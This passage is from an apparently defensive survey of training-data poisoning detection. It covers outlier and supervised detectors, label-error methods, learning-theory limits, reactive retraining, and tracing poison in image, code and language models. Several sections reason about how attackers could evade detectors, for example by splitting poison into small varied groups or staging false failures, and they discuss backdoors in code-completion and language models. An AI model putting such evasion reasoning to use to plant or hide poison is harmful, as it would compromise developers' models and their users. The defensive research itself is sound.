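Every detector found a smaller share of the Adap-Blend poison than of ordinary poison, though for some the difference was tiny. FLARE went from almost perfect to almost useless, even though its developers published it two years after Adap-Blend. Confusion Training missed all of the poison on one dataset but almost none on the other. PSBD found 90% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the clean images. SPECTRE had an unrealistic advantage because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the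 number of poisoned images.

AGPD performed well against Adap-Blend, but it found no poison in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. One detector can catch poison that another misses, which gives a defender some reason to run several. A detector's success against one evasive attack is also weak evidence that it will resist another.

SCR found at least 98% of the poison in every setting of the main comparison, including Adap-Blend on all three datasets. This is probably because it can detect poisoned images whose leftover differences from clean images share a direction, even if the poisoned images don't form a separate group.

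But SCR also makes assumptions. It removes images only from classes whose common shift is unusually strong compared with the other classes. When Yang and colleagues switched off this screening step, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images on average. The step suits an attacker who targets one class. Yang and colleagues assume this case and leave attackers with several target classes to future work. The twelve attacks in the comparison are all older than SCR, so their designers could not have planned around it. Yang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against SCR but evaluated it separately, so the 98% does not apply to it.

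### Attackers who expect labelled examples

An attacker who faces a supervised detector has to make the poison look normal by some general standard and also look unlike any poison the defender has already confirmed.

Han and colleagues discuss how an attacker might try to evade SAGE, which removes images that resemble confirmed poison more than confirmed clean images. The attacker could make the poison less similar to the confirmed poison or more similar to the confirmed clean images, but they see two obstacles. The attacker doesn't have the weights of the feature extractor that SAGE uses to compare images. Even an attacker with the weights wouldn't know which images the defender was going to verify, because the defender inspects them only after the poisoning. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows the verified images in advance.

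Keeping the extractor's weights secret may not hinder an attacker much. The recipe for training the extractor is public and takes half an hour to run, so an attacker could train a similar one. Geiping and colleagues also designed their poison to work on networks whose starting weights the attacker has never seen. An attacker's uncertainty about the verified images is better protection, but only if the attacker needs to avoid particular images.

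Han and colleagues write that more varied poison would undermine SAGE's central premise, that confirmed poison represents the rest. Such poison would not have to avoid particular images. They propose two tests but ran neither. One would penalise poison for lying close to a verified set, and the other would reward it for being diverse.

The clustered poison that defeated the neighbour rule would probably be the easiest kind for SAGE to find. If every poisoned example is nearly a copy of one of two originals, a defender who has confirmed one example of each can find all the others. If the defender uses both methods, the attacker therefore has to bunch the poison together to pass the neighbour rule but vary it to pass SAGE. The attacker could do both by splitting the poison into many small groups, since an example needs only five close neighbours to pass the neighbour rule, and a handful of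 confirmed examples would reveal only a few of the groups.

Han and colleagues expect variety to make each poisoned example less effective. A rough calculation for a linear model with the centre-distance rule suggests how much. If the boundary is at distance r from the class centre, poison has the most effect when it all sits at one point on the boundary. If the examples spread out along the boundary, their average moves inwards to distance a from the centre, and their typical distance from that average is √(r² − a²). With a = 0.9r, this is about 0.44r. If the position of the average is a fair measure of the attack's strength, an attacker who gives up a tenth of the strength can spread the examples by nearly half the radius. The features of a neural network don't follow such simple geometry, so the calculation is weak evidence about SAGE, but a defender shouldn't assume that variety weakens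 an attack much.

Labelled poison also helps little if individual examples carry no sign that a classifier can learn. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that even a classifier trained on the poison it was meant to remove did not reliably stop their attack on language models. However, the classifier was weak, with an accuracy of about 30% in telling five kinds of data apart.

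## Why is natural noise easier to detect than deliberate poison?

Natural noise consists of unintended errors, such as labelling mistakes and sensor faults. Koh and colleagues think that anomaly detectors usually do well on outliers that arise independently of one another, for instance through natural noise. The poisoned examples got through the five filters because the attacker had placed them to work together.

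Besides independence, natural noise has two other properties that help a detector learn from labelled outliers. Its source tends to change slowly (stability) and doesn't react to the detector (indifference).

### What each property does for a detector

Suppose a photo archive has mislabelled 3% of its pictures, each through a separate mistake. The chance that a picture's five nearest neighbours are all mislabelled is 0.03⁵, or about one in 40 million, so a wrong label almost always stands out from correct ones around it. An attacker can avoid this by placing six poisoned examples close together, as in the clustered poison.

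Detection tests are also more reliable when the errors are independent. A hundred independent errors are enough to estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If an attacker makes all 100 from one template, they provide little more information than a single example.

Annotators who confuse leopards with jaguars this year will probably do so next year, so the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones roughly holds for natural noise. A defender can therefore take years to collect labelled examples of these mistakes. An attacker who changes method can make much of a similar collection of poisoned examples useless in a day.

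Natural noise doesn't change in response to being detected. A faulty camera keeps producing the same streaks after someone trains a detector to recognise them, so the detection rate in tests should hold up in use. An opponent who reacts to the detector can quickly ruin that rate, as the simulated spammers did by adding 20 words to each email.

Natural noise can change over time without responding to attempts to detect it. As a sensor wears out, for example, its errors change in the same way whether or not anyone is checking them.

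### Random and malicious noise in learning theory

Theorists have calculated how much corruption a learner can tolerate and still find a nearly correct rule. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or an innocent traveller is blamed for contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. Each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the other labels and of what the traveller is like.

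A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so every worse rule disagrees more often. With enough examples, the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements and almost certainly get one that is nearly correct.

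Even 40% wrong labels are tolerable. The correct rule then disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule with an error rate of 10% disagrees with 42%. Telling these apart only takes more data. If there are N candidate rules, including the correct one, then

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough to reach an error below e with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and 99% confidence, that is about 2,400 examples when there is almost no noise, 3,600 when 9% of the labels are wrong and 61,000 when 40% are. (Searching through all the candidate rules can take impractically long, but that is a separate difficulty.)

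A learner with a good rule can find the wrong labels by flagging every label that disagrees with the rule. If labels are flipped at random, a rule with a 1% error rate finds 99% of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) replaced the random mistakes with an attacker who knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power. With probability β, the attacker substitutes anything for the next example. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any set of candidate rules, no learner can guarantee an error below e unless β is less than e/(1 + e). For e = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

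The proof uses two different truths under which the attacker can produce the same data. A spam filter can illustrate this abstract argument. Suppose that prize offers are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate. Under one truth, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate, and under the other, the reverse holds. Whichever of the two is spam makes up 10% of genuine spam, and the other makes up 10% of genuine legitimate email. For every 100 genuine emails of each class, the attacker plants 10 false ones.

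| What the learner receives | If invoices are spam | If newsletters are spam |
|---|---|---|
| 110 emails labelled spam | 90 prize offers, 10 invoices, 10 planted newsletters | 90 prize offers, 10 planted invoices, 10 newsletters |
| 110 emails labelled legitimate | 90 personal letters, 10 planted invoices, 10 newsletters | 90 personal letters, 10 invoices, 10 planted newsletters |

The two columns are identical except for the word "planted", which isn't visible to the learner. A filter that classifies every email correctly under one truth misclassifies 10% of each class under the other, and no filter has an error below 10% under both. Collecting more emails doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The attacker planted 10 of every 110 emails, which is the 9% in the theorem. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, the learner would have needed only about one and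 a half times as many examples as without noise.

An outlier detector can't solve this either. The newsletters labelled as spam could be poison or genuine spam, and nothing in the data shows which. A single newsletter with a verified label would be enough to tell. But if the disputed 10% consisted of hundreds of small categories, the defender would need verified examples from most of them.

The limit applies to the worst case, where a guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of data. Real data may not contain two such well-balanced truths. For example, 3% poison barely harmed the classifier for handwritten ones and sevens. Kearns and Li also showed that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements still works if β is below e/4, which is 2.5% for a target error of 10%. Learning close to the limit takes a great deal of data, at least of the order of e/Δ² examples if β is below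 the limit by Δ, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*.

In this model, chance still decides which examples the attacker may replace, so the damage comes from the attacker's choice of what they contain. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied an attacker who also chooses which examples to corrupt. They found that how the two attackers compare depends greatly on whether the learning algorithm must handle every data distribution or only one fixed distribution.

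### How many natural errors do detectors find?

Natural noise is hard for some detectors to catch. Randomly mislabelled emails often got past the distance filter of Paudice and colleagues. Detectors of labelling mistakes usually compare each label with a trained model's prediction instead.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed what became a standard method of this kind. It has three main steps.

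1. The defender trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict class probabilities for the rest, then rotates the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each class, the defender averages the probability that the model gives to that class over all examples that carry its label. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
3. If a picture labelled "fox" has a probability of being a dog that exceeds the threshold for dogs, the defender counts it as a likely dog. (If several classes pass their thresholds, the most probable one counts.)

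The separate thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about dogs than about foxes.

The method explicitly assumes that the chance of each labelling mistake depends only on the true class, and that one image's label doesn't affect another's. A leopard can still be more likely to be labelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub. Northcutt and colleagues switched 20 or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 in a way that satisfied these assumptions. Four versions of the method found 78 to 96% of the wrong labels, and 64 to 82% of the labels they flagged were wrong.

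Real mistakes turned out to be harder to detect. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Crowd workers checked the flagged examples, or a random sample where there were too many. On average, they confirmed 51% as errors, which implied that at least 3.3% of the labels in these datasets were wrong.

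Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures to find out what the method had missed. They found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. The method had flagged only 11% of all the pictures, so it found roughly a quarter of the errors. Many of the missed errors were ambiguous, such as a picture that shows two objects when the dataset allows only one label. The method found about 40% of the errors for which the model had suggested the right label. Both estimates are rough, because the experts looked at about the same number of pictures from every class.

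More recent methods do better, but the gap between artificial and real errors remains. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors. The most reliable one averages a model's predicted probabilities over all of training, including the early period before the model has memorised the wrong labels. It then measures how much higher the average probability is for the most likely other class than for the given label. Each detector flagged exactly as many examples as there were errors, so the last column of the table also gives the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled.

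| Dataset | Source of the errors | Labels that were wrong | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random flips | 20% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random flips | 50% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Human annotators, combined labels | 9% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Human annotators, worst labels | 40% | 87% |
| Clothing1M | Real errors | 38% | 72% |
| Food-101N | Real errors | 19% | 65% |

The fairest comparison is between 50% random flips and 40% human errors on CIFAR-10, because both use the same pictures and have similar error rates. The detector missed 6% of the random flips but 13% of the human errors. People tend to mislabel the same confusing pictures, which violates the assumption that errors depend only on the true class. The kind of data also matters. On seven datasets of measurements and records with 20% random flips, the same detector's miss rate ranged from 0.2% for mushrooms to 31% for a small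 set of fetal heart recordings.

Setting the threshold is difficult even for natural noise. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning often ranked suspicious examples about as well as the newer method, but its thresholds made it miss many wrong labels, and it found only 42% of them in a chest X-ray dataset. In one case, fine-tuning a model on data cleaned by the newer method reduced the model's test error by 34%. Ranking can also go wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), methods for finding mistakes in labelled objects reached the same maximum detection rate but differed considerably in how highly they ranked the true errors, so a person checking the top of each list would have found more errors with some methods than with others.

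None of these detectors needs labelled mistakes. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) comes closer to supervised outlier detection. The researchers added errors to the labels of street scenes and other images, then trained detectors to find them. The detectors then found real mistakes in five public image collections. This approach can work because annotators' errors are fairly easy to imitate and don't change in response. An attacker who knew which imitations a detector had trained on could avoid them.

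Beyond the three properties, natural noise has two advantages for the defender. It is usually much more common than poison, so a larger share of what a detector flags is actually wrong. Each error also does little harm. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the detector finds 93% of them, about 1.4% of the original labels are still wrong, which a learner can easily tolerate if those errors are random. In contrast, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor, even though they made up a far smaller share of the training text.

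### Cases between noise and attack

Many sources of bad data have only some of the three properties. The table compares four such sources with a simple slip and an adaptive attacker.

| Source | Independence | Stability | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling slip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator with a consistent misunderstanding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor that drifts | No | Over short periods | Yes |
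| Web spam aimed at search engines | No | Until search engines change | Mostly |
| Fraud | No | For a while | Depends on how the detector is used |
| Adaptive attacker | No | No | No |

An annotator who thinks that wolves are huskies will repeatedly mislabel wolves. If this annotator has labelled most of the wolves, a model trained on the data learns to predict the wrong labels, so detectors that rely on disagreement between the model's predictions and the labels fail. Pickler and colleagues observed this kind of failure in one class of Clothing1M, where 1,185 labels were wrong and only 149 were right. Most detectors did no better there than random guessing, although something other than a misunderstanding may have caused the wrong labels.

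Models seem to learn consistent mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, came first against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce more of the systematic errors. Part of the reversal may come from how they selected the pictures, since they found the errors using the predictions of a similar small model, ResNet-50.

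Labelled outliers are especially valuable when an annotator keeps making the same mistake. A few wolves with corrected labels are enough to train a classifier to recognise the error, which the annotator will repeat until somebody points it out. This lack of independence between errors hurts a detector designed for scattered errors, but it can help one that already has examples of the pattern.

A drifting sensor's errors are harder to detect because they change over time. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high after one month, 0.2 after two and so on. Each error is almost the same as the one before, so labelled readings from this month will still be useful next month, but in three years the error will have grown to more than three degrees. The defender can deal with this by regularly comparing the thermometer with a reliable one, because checking it more often doesn't make it drift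 faster.

Sudden equipment faults are less predictable. Kearns and Li note that their model of malicious errors can also describe natural "error bursts", in which transmission equipment malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. They doubt that errors in real computing environments are as well behaved as simpler models assume. A short burst may be over before anyone has labelled an example, so the absence of an adversary doesn't by itself make natural noise easy to detect.

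Mass-produced web spam is deliberate, but it usually targets search engines. Someone who publishes thousands of nearly identical pages about cheap loans wants visitors, and the pages end up in a language model's training text by accident. Because the pages share a template, a few labelled examples may be enough to find the rest. Spammers can keep using a template until search engines can detect it, and then many may change their templates at about the same time.

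These spammers have no reason to care whether a model's developer deletes their pages. But a developer's filter can still miss their spam if it looks for the same signs as a search engine's, because spam designed to get past one will often get past the other. Spammers would also start to care about developers' filters if they began trying to influence what chatbots recommend, and their pages might look no different at first.

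Whether fraudsters change their methods also depends on what the detector is for. A gang that has found a method that works will probably repeat it, so its frauds stay similar for a while. If the retailer uses a detector to block payments, the gang notices the refusals and tries something else. If the retailer uses it only to remove fraudulent records before training a model that predicts demand, the gang still gets its money, so it has no reason to react and no way of knowing that the detector exists. Koh and colleagues' example of the retailer is therefore less adversarial than it looks, as long as the retailer keeps the two uses separate. If one detector does both, changes that the gang makes to get payments through will also hide its records from the data cleaning.

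The detector has access only to the examples, not to the intentions behind them, so poison from someone who uses the same public tool for years without thinking about detectors may be easier to catch than an unusual hardware fault. Intent still matters because a person who wants the poison to work has a reason to coordinate the examples, change methods and study the detector, which threatens all three properties. Indifference to the detector is probably the most important of them, since an attacker who reacts to the detector can give up the other two whenever that helps.

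## Can defenders keep up by retraining on new attacks?

Defenders can respond to new attacks by retraining the detector. After somebody notices that a model has misbehaved, investigators find and label the poisoned examples that caused the failure, and the defender retrains the detector with them included. Attackers whose poison no longer gets through then change their methods, and the cycle repeats. For this approach to work, future poison has to resemble past poison only until the next retraining.

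### The best case for reacting

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that, under certain conditions, a defender who learns from past attacks can do almost as well as one with the best fixed plan. Security experts, however, usually recommend planning ahead over responding to attacks as they come.

In their model, a company divides a security budget B among its weak points. An attacker who uses weak point e has to pay d(e)/w(e), where d(e) is the amount the company spends on e and w(e) measures how hard e is to defend. An attack may pass through several weak points, and its reward depends on what it reaches. Each round has four steps.

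1. The defender divides the budget.
2. The attacker, who knows the division, chooses an attack.
3. The defender learns which weak points the attacker used.
4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the reward.

The defender knows none of the weak points at the start and never learns the rewards. It gives each weak point e that attackers have used a share of the budget proportional to (1/β)^(n(e)/w(e)), where n(e) is the number of times they have used it and β is below 1. If 1/β is 1.2 and every w(e) is 1, a point that attackers have used 11 times gets about six times the budget of one they have used once. The defender moves β closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, to avoid overreacting to the latest one.

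Barth and colleagues compared the attacker's average profit per attack with what the same attacks would have earned against any fixed division of the budget, including the best one in hindsight. The attacker's advantage from facing the reactive defender is at most

B·√(ln E / 2T) + B·(ln E + v)/T,

where T is the number of attacks, E the number of weak points and v the average of 1/w(e). With 100 weak points and every w(e) equal to 1, this limit is 21% of the budget after 100 attacks, 5% after 1,000 and less than 2% after 10,000. For the first ten attacks it is more than the whole budget, which is the most the difference could ever be, so it guarantees nothing.

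Reacting can also be far better than planning with poor information. Suppose 20 targets look alike to the defender, but only one is worth anything to an attacker. A planner who doesn't know which target is valuable would protect all 20 equally, and the attacker would earn 20 times as much per dollar spent as under the best plan. A reactive defender sees where the attacks go and moves the budget there.

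The guarantee holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty, and the defender can see each attack afterwards. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that a company regrets but survives. They consider reactive defence unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to apply what the defender learned.

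### What changes when the attack is poison

The model can be applied to poisoning by treating each kind of poison as a weak point, and the defender's labelling effort and tolerance for losing clean data as the budget.

The guarantee therefore means little when attackers keep changing methods. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks uses a new kind of poison. The reactive defender has spent the whole budget on old kinds, so each attack costs the attacker nothing. The best fixed plan would spread the budget over all 1,000 kinds, so each attack would cost the attacker a thousandth of that budget. The theorem still holds, but only because the best fixed plan does almost as badly as reacting.

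Whether a single attack is catastrophic depends on what the model is used for. A misclassified film review does little harm, but a backdoored coding agent might give an attacker control of a company's systems the first time someone uses the trigger.

A bigger problem is that a backdoor has no visible effect until somebody uses it, whereas a theft leaves money missing. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the main reason poisoning is hard to defend against. The defender has to look for the vulnerability before anything has activated it.

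Retraining a detector is cheap, but the new detector only cleans the next training set. A model already trained on poisoned data stays affected until its developer repairs or replaces it, and replacing a large language model means repeating the most expensive part of its development.

Some models keep learning from new data after release, which shortens the wait for a clean version but also continuously exposes them to new poison. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez, 2019) proposed combining classifiers that learn at different speeds and adjusting the combination over time. The slower ones presumably absorb less of a burst of poison, and the faster ones keep up with legitimate changes in the data.

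### Tracing a failure back to the training data

After discovering a failure, investigators need to find the training examples that caused it. Shan and colleagues start with one misclassified input, the model and its complete training set.

1. They calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model unlearned each training example.
2. They divide the examples into two clusters according to these shifts.
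3. They fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while remembering everything else. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the cluster is innocent and they set it aside.
4. They divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no further cluster turns out to be innocent. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

In one test, the original model's loss corresponded to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. Forgetting a clean cluster raised this probability to about 98%, while forgetting the poison lowered it to about 0.1%.

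The method works on groups of examples because poisoned examples usually have their harmful effect in combination. An older tool, the influence function, estimates how much the model's output would change if a single example had more or less weight in training. When Shan and colleagues tried it on a simple backdoor, less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found less than 69% of the poisoned examples. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, their own method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Their method took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

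Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid being traced. Attackers who moved their poison closer to clean data mostly weakened their own attack. One backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, and the tracing method still found 97% of the poison.

These results come from favourable conditions, since 10% of the training data was poisoned in the standard backdoor tests. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a tracing method for models that many participants train jointly without pooling their data. They also found that Shan's method does less well when the training data is unbalanced.

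Shan's method did much worse on code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) made code-completion models suggest insecure code, usually by planting 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% of the poison, while their own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. CodeTracer starts with a bad completion that a user has reported. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search finds the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code, and the language model then judges whether each file behaves in the same way. Tracing one completion cost about $0.33. After Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded in at most 3% of attempts.

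CodeTracer's false positive rate rounds to zero, but in one example it flagged 40 clean files along with about 20 poisoned ones. About two thirds of the flagged files were clean, perhaps because honest programmers also write insecure code. Deleting 60 files out of 80,000 does almost no harm, but accusing the programmers who wrote them would be a serious mistake. A detector trained on all 60 as examples of poison would also learn to flag careless code.

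How well investigators can trace a language model's bad responses to poisoned examples depends heavily on how they measure influence. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced backdoors in three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the 100 examples that the standard influence function ranked highest, only three to five were poisoned on average. Their method, RepT, compares each training example with the bad response, using both the model's internal representation of each and the direction in which training would push that representation. Almost all of RepT's top 100 were poisoned.

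Even exact calculations can identify different examples as responsible if the question changes. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even when both calculations are exact. An investigator therefore has to specify the failure carefully, because asking why the model suggested an insecure function may lead to different files than asking why it found the text likely.

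Influence functions also tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has many parameters relative to its data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) presents simple poisoning attacks that exploit this to escape detection, and gives a corrected calculation that catches them.

A rough ranking can still help repair a model. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, the most influential 20% of training examples contained 87–89% of the poison. The researchers filtered these examples further, then reversed the usual training step on the suspected poison to make the model forget it. The developer avoids a full retraining, but the model keeps what it learned from any poison the ranking missed.

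### Can people label the poison?

When nothing visibly fails, a defender who wants new labelled examples has to find them by inspecting the data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works by hiring 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and giving each of them 1,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs with their labels. There were 16 sets of photographs, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack.

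| What the attack changed | Poison that inspectors missed |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% |
| Labels and images | 11% |
| Images only | more than 86% |

Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the altered ones, so the inspectors were barely better than chance when the labels were correct. Larger photographs might have made the changes easier to see.

The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images. If that rate was similar for every kind of attack, only about 15% of the images they flagged were actually poisoned when the attack changed only images, and just over half were when it changed only labels. A detector trained on these verdicts would learn largely from clean images labelled as poison.

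Missed poison ends up among the examples that the defender trusts, which causes a different problem. Zeng, Pan and colleagues put some poison into the trusted clean sets of five defences. The frequency-based detector looks for poisoned images, and MNTD looks for backdoored models. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse remove backdoors from models, and MW-Net trains models on data with wrong labels.

| Defence | Measure | Pure trusted set | Poison added | Contaminated trusted set |
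|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | Poison found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3% |
| MNTD | Ranking of backdoored above clean models (guessing gives 50%) | 99.9% | 10 of 1,000 | 63% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 13% | 8 of 1,000 | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 19% | 30 of 1,000 | 63% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy on ordinary images | 91% | 20 of 100 | 82% |

The study's abstract gives a contamination figure of less than 1%, but that figure applies only to I-BAU. MW-Net was fairly robust, since it still beat the 70% accuracy of an undefended model when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled. The frequency-based detector's collapse is the most worrying, because a single bad image caused it.

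One bad image is easy to miss. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned, and a defender picks 100 images at random and has people inspect them. If the attack leaves the labels correct and inspectors miss 86% of the poison, there is a 58% chance that at least one poisoned image stays in the trusted set. If the attack changes labels too, the chance is about 10%. (SAGE's verified set also has to be correct.)

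Zeng, Pan and colleagues suggest choosing the trusted set with a program called Meta-Sift. It searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, on the theory that poison and clean data follow different patterns. A defence may need less than 1% of the data as its clean set, so Meta-Sift can leave out everything doubtful, and the sets it selected were completely clean under a wide range of attacks. This could supply the clean examples for a verified set, but a supervised detector also needs confirmed poison.

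Tracing is a better source of confirmed poison than inspection because it judges examples by their effect on the model rather than their appearance. Shan's method found about 97% of the poison in two image attacks that left the labels correct, which human inspectors can hardly see. But tracing needs an observed failure, and an attacker might stage or invent one that leads investigators to blame an innocent supplier. A detector retrained on the result would then throw out good data. Both Shan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review such cases. For subtly altered photographs, that person would need records of where each example came from, since looking at the pictures would hardly help.

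### Preparing with simulated attacks

A defender can simulate attacks instead of waiting for real ones. Because the defender made the poison, the labels are always right and require no extra work. Simulation can also cover methods that real attackers may have used without anyone noticing.

Its limits are easy to express. Suppose a share c of future poison is of the kinds that the defender simulated, and the detector misses a share m of those. In the worst case it misses everything else, so its overall miss rate could be as high as

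cm + (1 − c).

If c is 70% and m is 4%, this is about 33%. Improving the detector on the simulated kinds of attack can remove at most 2.8 percentage points. The other 30 points come from attacks the simulator left out (smooth triggers, in the case of the frequency-based detector). An attacker who can guess what the simulator covers will choose something else.

Simulating more kinds of attack raises c only if attackers use them, and each kind may add false alarms. Fifty detectors, each with an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, would together flag almost 5% of the clean data. Barth and colleagues make a related argument about spending. A vendor who finds five equally severe flaws in a product might plan to spend equally on all five, although attackers are exploiting only one.

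Simulation is probably most useful after a real attack has been discovered. If investigators work out how the attacker made the poison, they can produce thousands of variations with other triggers and targets. Retraining on these variations protects against a whole family of attacks, but the attacker's next method may fall outside that family.

### When retraining pays off

Suppose attackers use a method N times before they drop it, the first L attacks succeed before the retrained detector is ready, and the detector then stops a share d of the rest. The share of attacks that the defender stops is

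d(N − L)/N.

If a gang attempts one fraud a day for a year, and a retailer needs a week to respond to each new method with a detector that catches 96% of attempts, the result depends on how often the gang changes its method. The retailer catches 94% of the year's attempts if the gang never changes, 29% if it changes every ten days, and none if it changes every week.

The defender can reduce L with faster reporting, tracing and retraining. For a public service like Poison Fountain, whose output a defender can sample in advance, L can be close to zero.

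Defenders can retrain on a new attack only after someone has detected and labelled it. But the attacker decides how often to attack, and a backdoor may need to work only once. Since each use risks discovery, the attacker has good reason to save it for a valuable target. If the victim then blames the damage on an ordinary bug or a stolen password, defenders have no labelled example to retrain on.

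N also depends on who shares the examples. If an attacker uses the same method once against each of 50 developers, and each developer keeps it secret, N is 1 for all of them and retraining stops none of the attacks. If the first victim quickly traces the poison and shares it, the other 49 may be able to filter it out. If all 50 trained on the same poisoned web pages before the first failure was discovered, sharing comes too late to prevent the poisoning, though they would know what to look for in their data.

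## Can a defence avoid assumptions about the attack?

A supervised detector works only if future poison resembles past poison, and frequent retraining only shortens how long the resemblance has to last. Several defences don't use past poison and rely instead on assumptions about the clean data, the number of examples the attacker controls, or the people who supply the data. Some of these assumptions may be harder for attackers to violate, but each defence has its own drawbacks.

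### A trusted clean set

An attacker can't shift a scoring rule or threshold that the defender sets using only a trusted clean set. Such a set also lets the defender guarantee a limit on the false positive rate, whatever the scoring rule. Suppose the defender scores 100 trusted examples and flags every new example that scores at least as high as the sixth-highest of them. If a new clean example comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being flagged is 6/101, or about 6%.

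The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. It also fails for legitimate data that the trusted set doesn't represent, and somebody has to do the checking. (A single missed image ruined one of the defences that Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested.)

Poisoned examples inside the boundary can do harm even if the attacker can't move it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) works out how much damage they can do to a defender who knows the true average of each class, as if from a perfect trusted set. This defender removes examples that are too far from their class average, either overall or along the line between the two averages, then trains a linear support vector machine on the rest.

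Their calculation covers every possible attack at once. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the surviving poison, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of any other model θ. For a fixed θ, the worst possible poison consists of copies of whichever permitted example θ fits worst. The trained model's average loss on clean data is therefore at most

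L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where L(θ) is the average loss of θ on clean data, ε is the poison fraction relative to the clean data, and the maximum is over all examples inside the boundary. The search for the θ that makes this limit lowest also produces a strong attack, which shows how tight the limit is.

| Dataset | Poison added | Source of the class averages | Error under attack | Calculated limit on the error |
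|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 30% | Clean data | 4% or less | 7% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | Clean data | 4% or less | 10% |
| Film reviews | 3% | Clean data | 23% | Well above the attack |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 30% | Poisoned data | 40% | – |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | Poisoned data | 22% | – |

On the image datasets, a defender who knew the true averages did much better than one who used averages distorted by 30% poison. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that these datasets were safe even when the defender used the distorted averages. But on the film reviews, 3% poison nearly doubled the error, from 12% without an attack, even when the defender knew the true averages.

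The limits are approximate because they depend on two assumptions, that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and that removing clean outliers makes little difference. The second may be optimistic, because the thresholds used, at the 70th percentile of the clean data, would make a real defender discard at least 30% of it. The limits also don't apply to neural networks, and calculating them requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend them for comparing defences at the design stage, not for certifying a model in use.

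### Assuming that clean data has limited spread

A distance filter accepts poison that lies at an ordinary distance from the centre, even if it all lies in the same direction. If the clean data has d independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about √d. Poison that makes up a share s of the data can therefore move the average by about

s√d.

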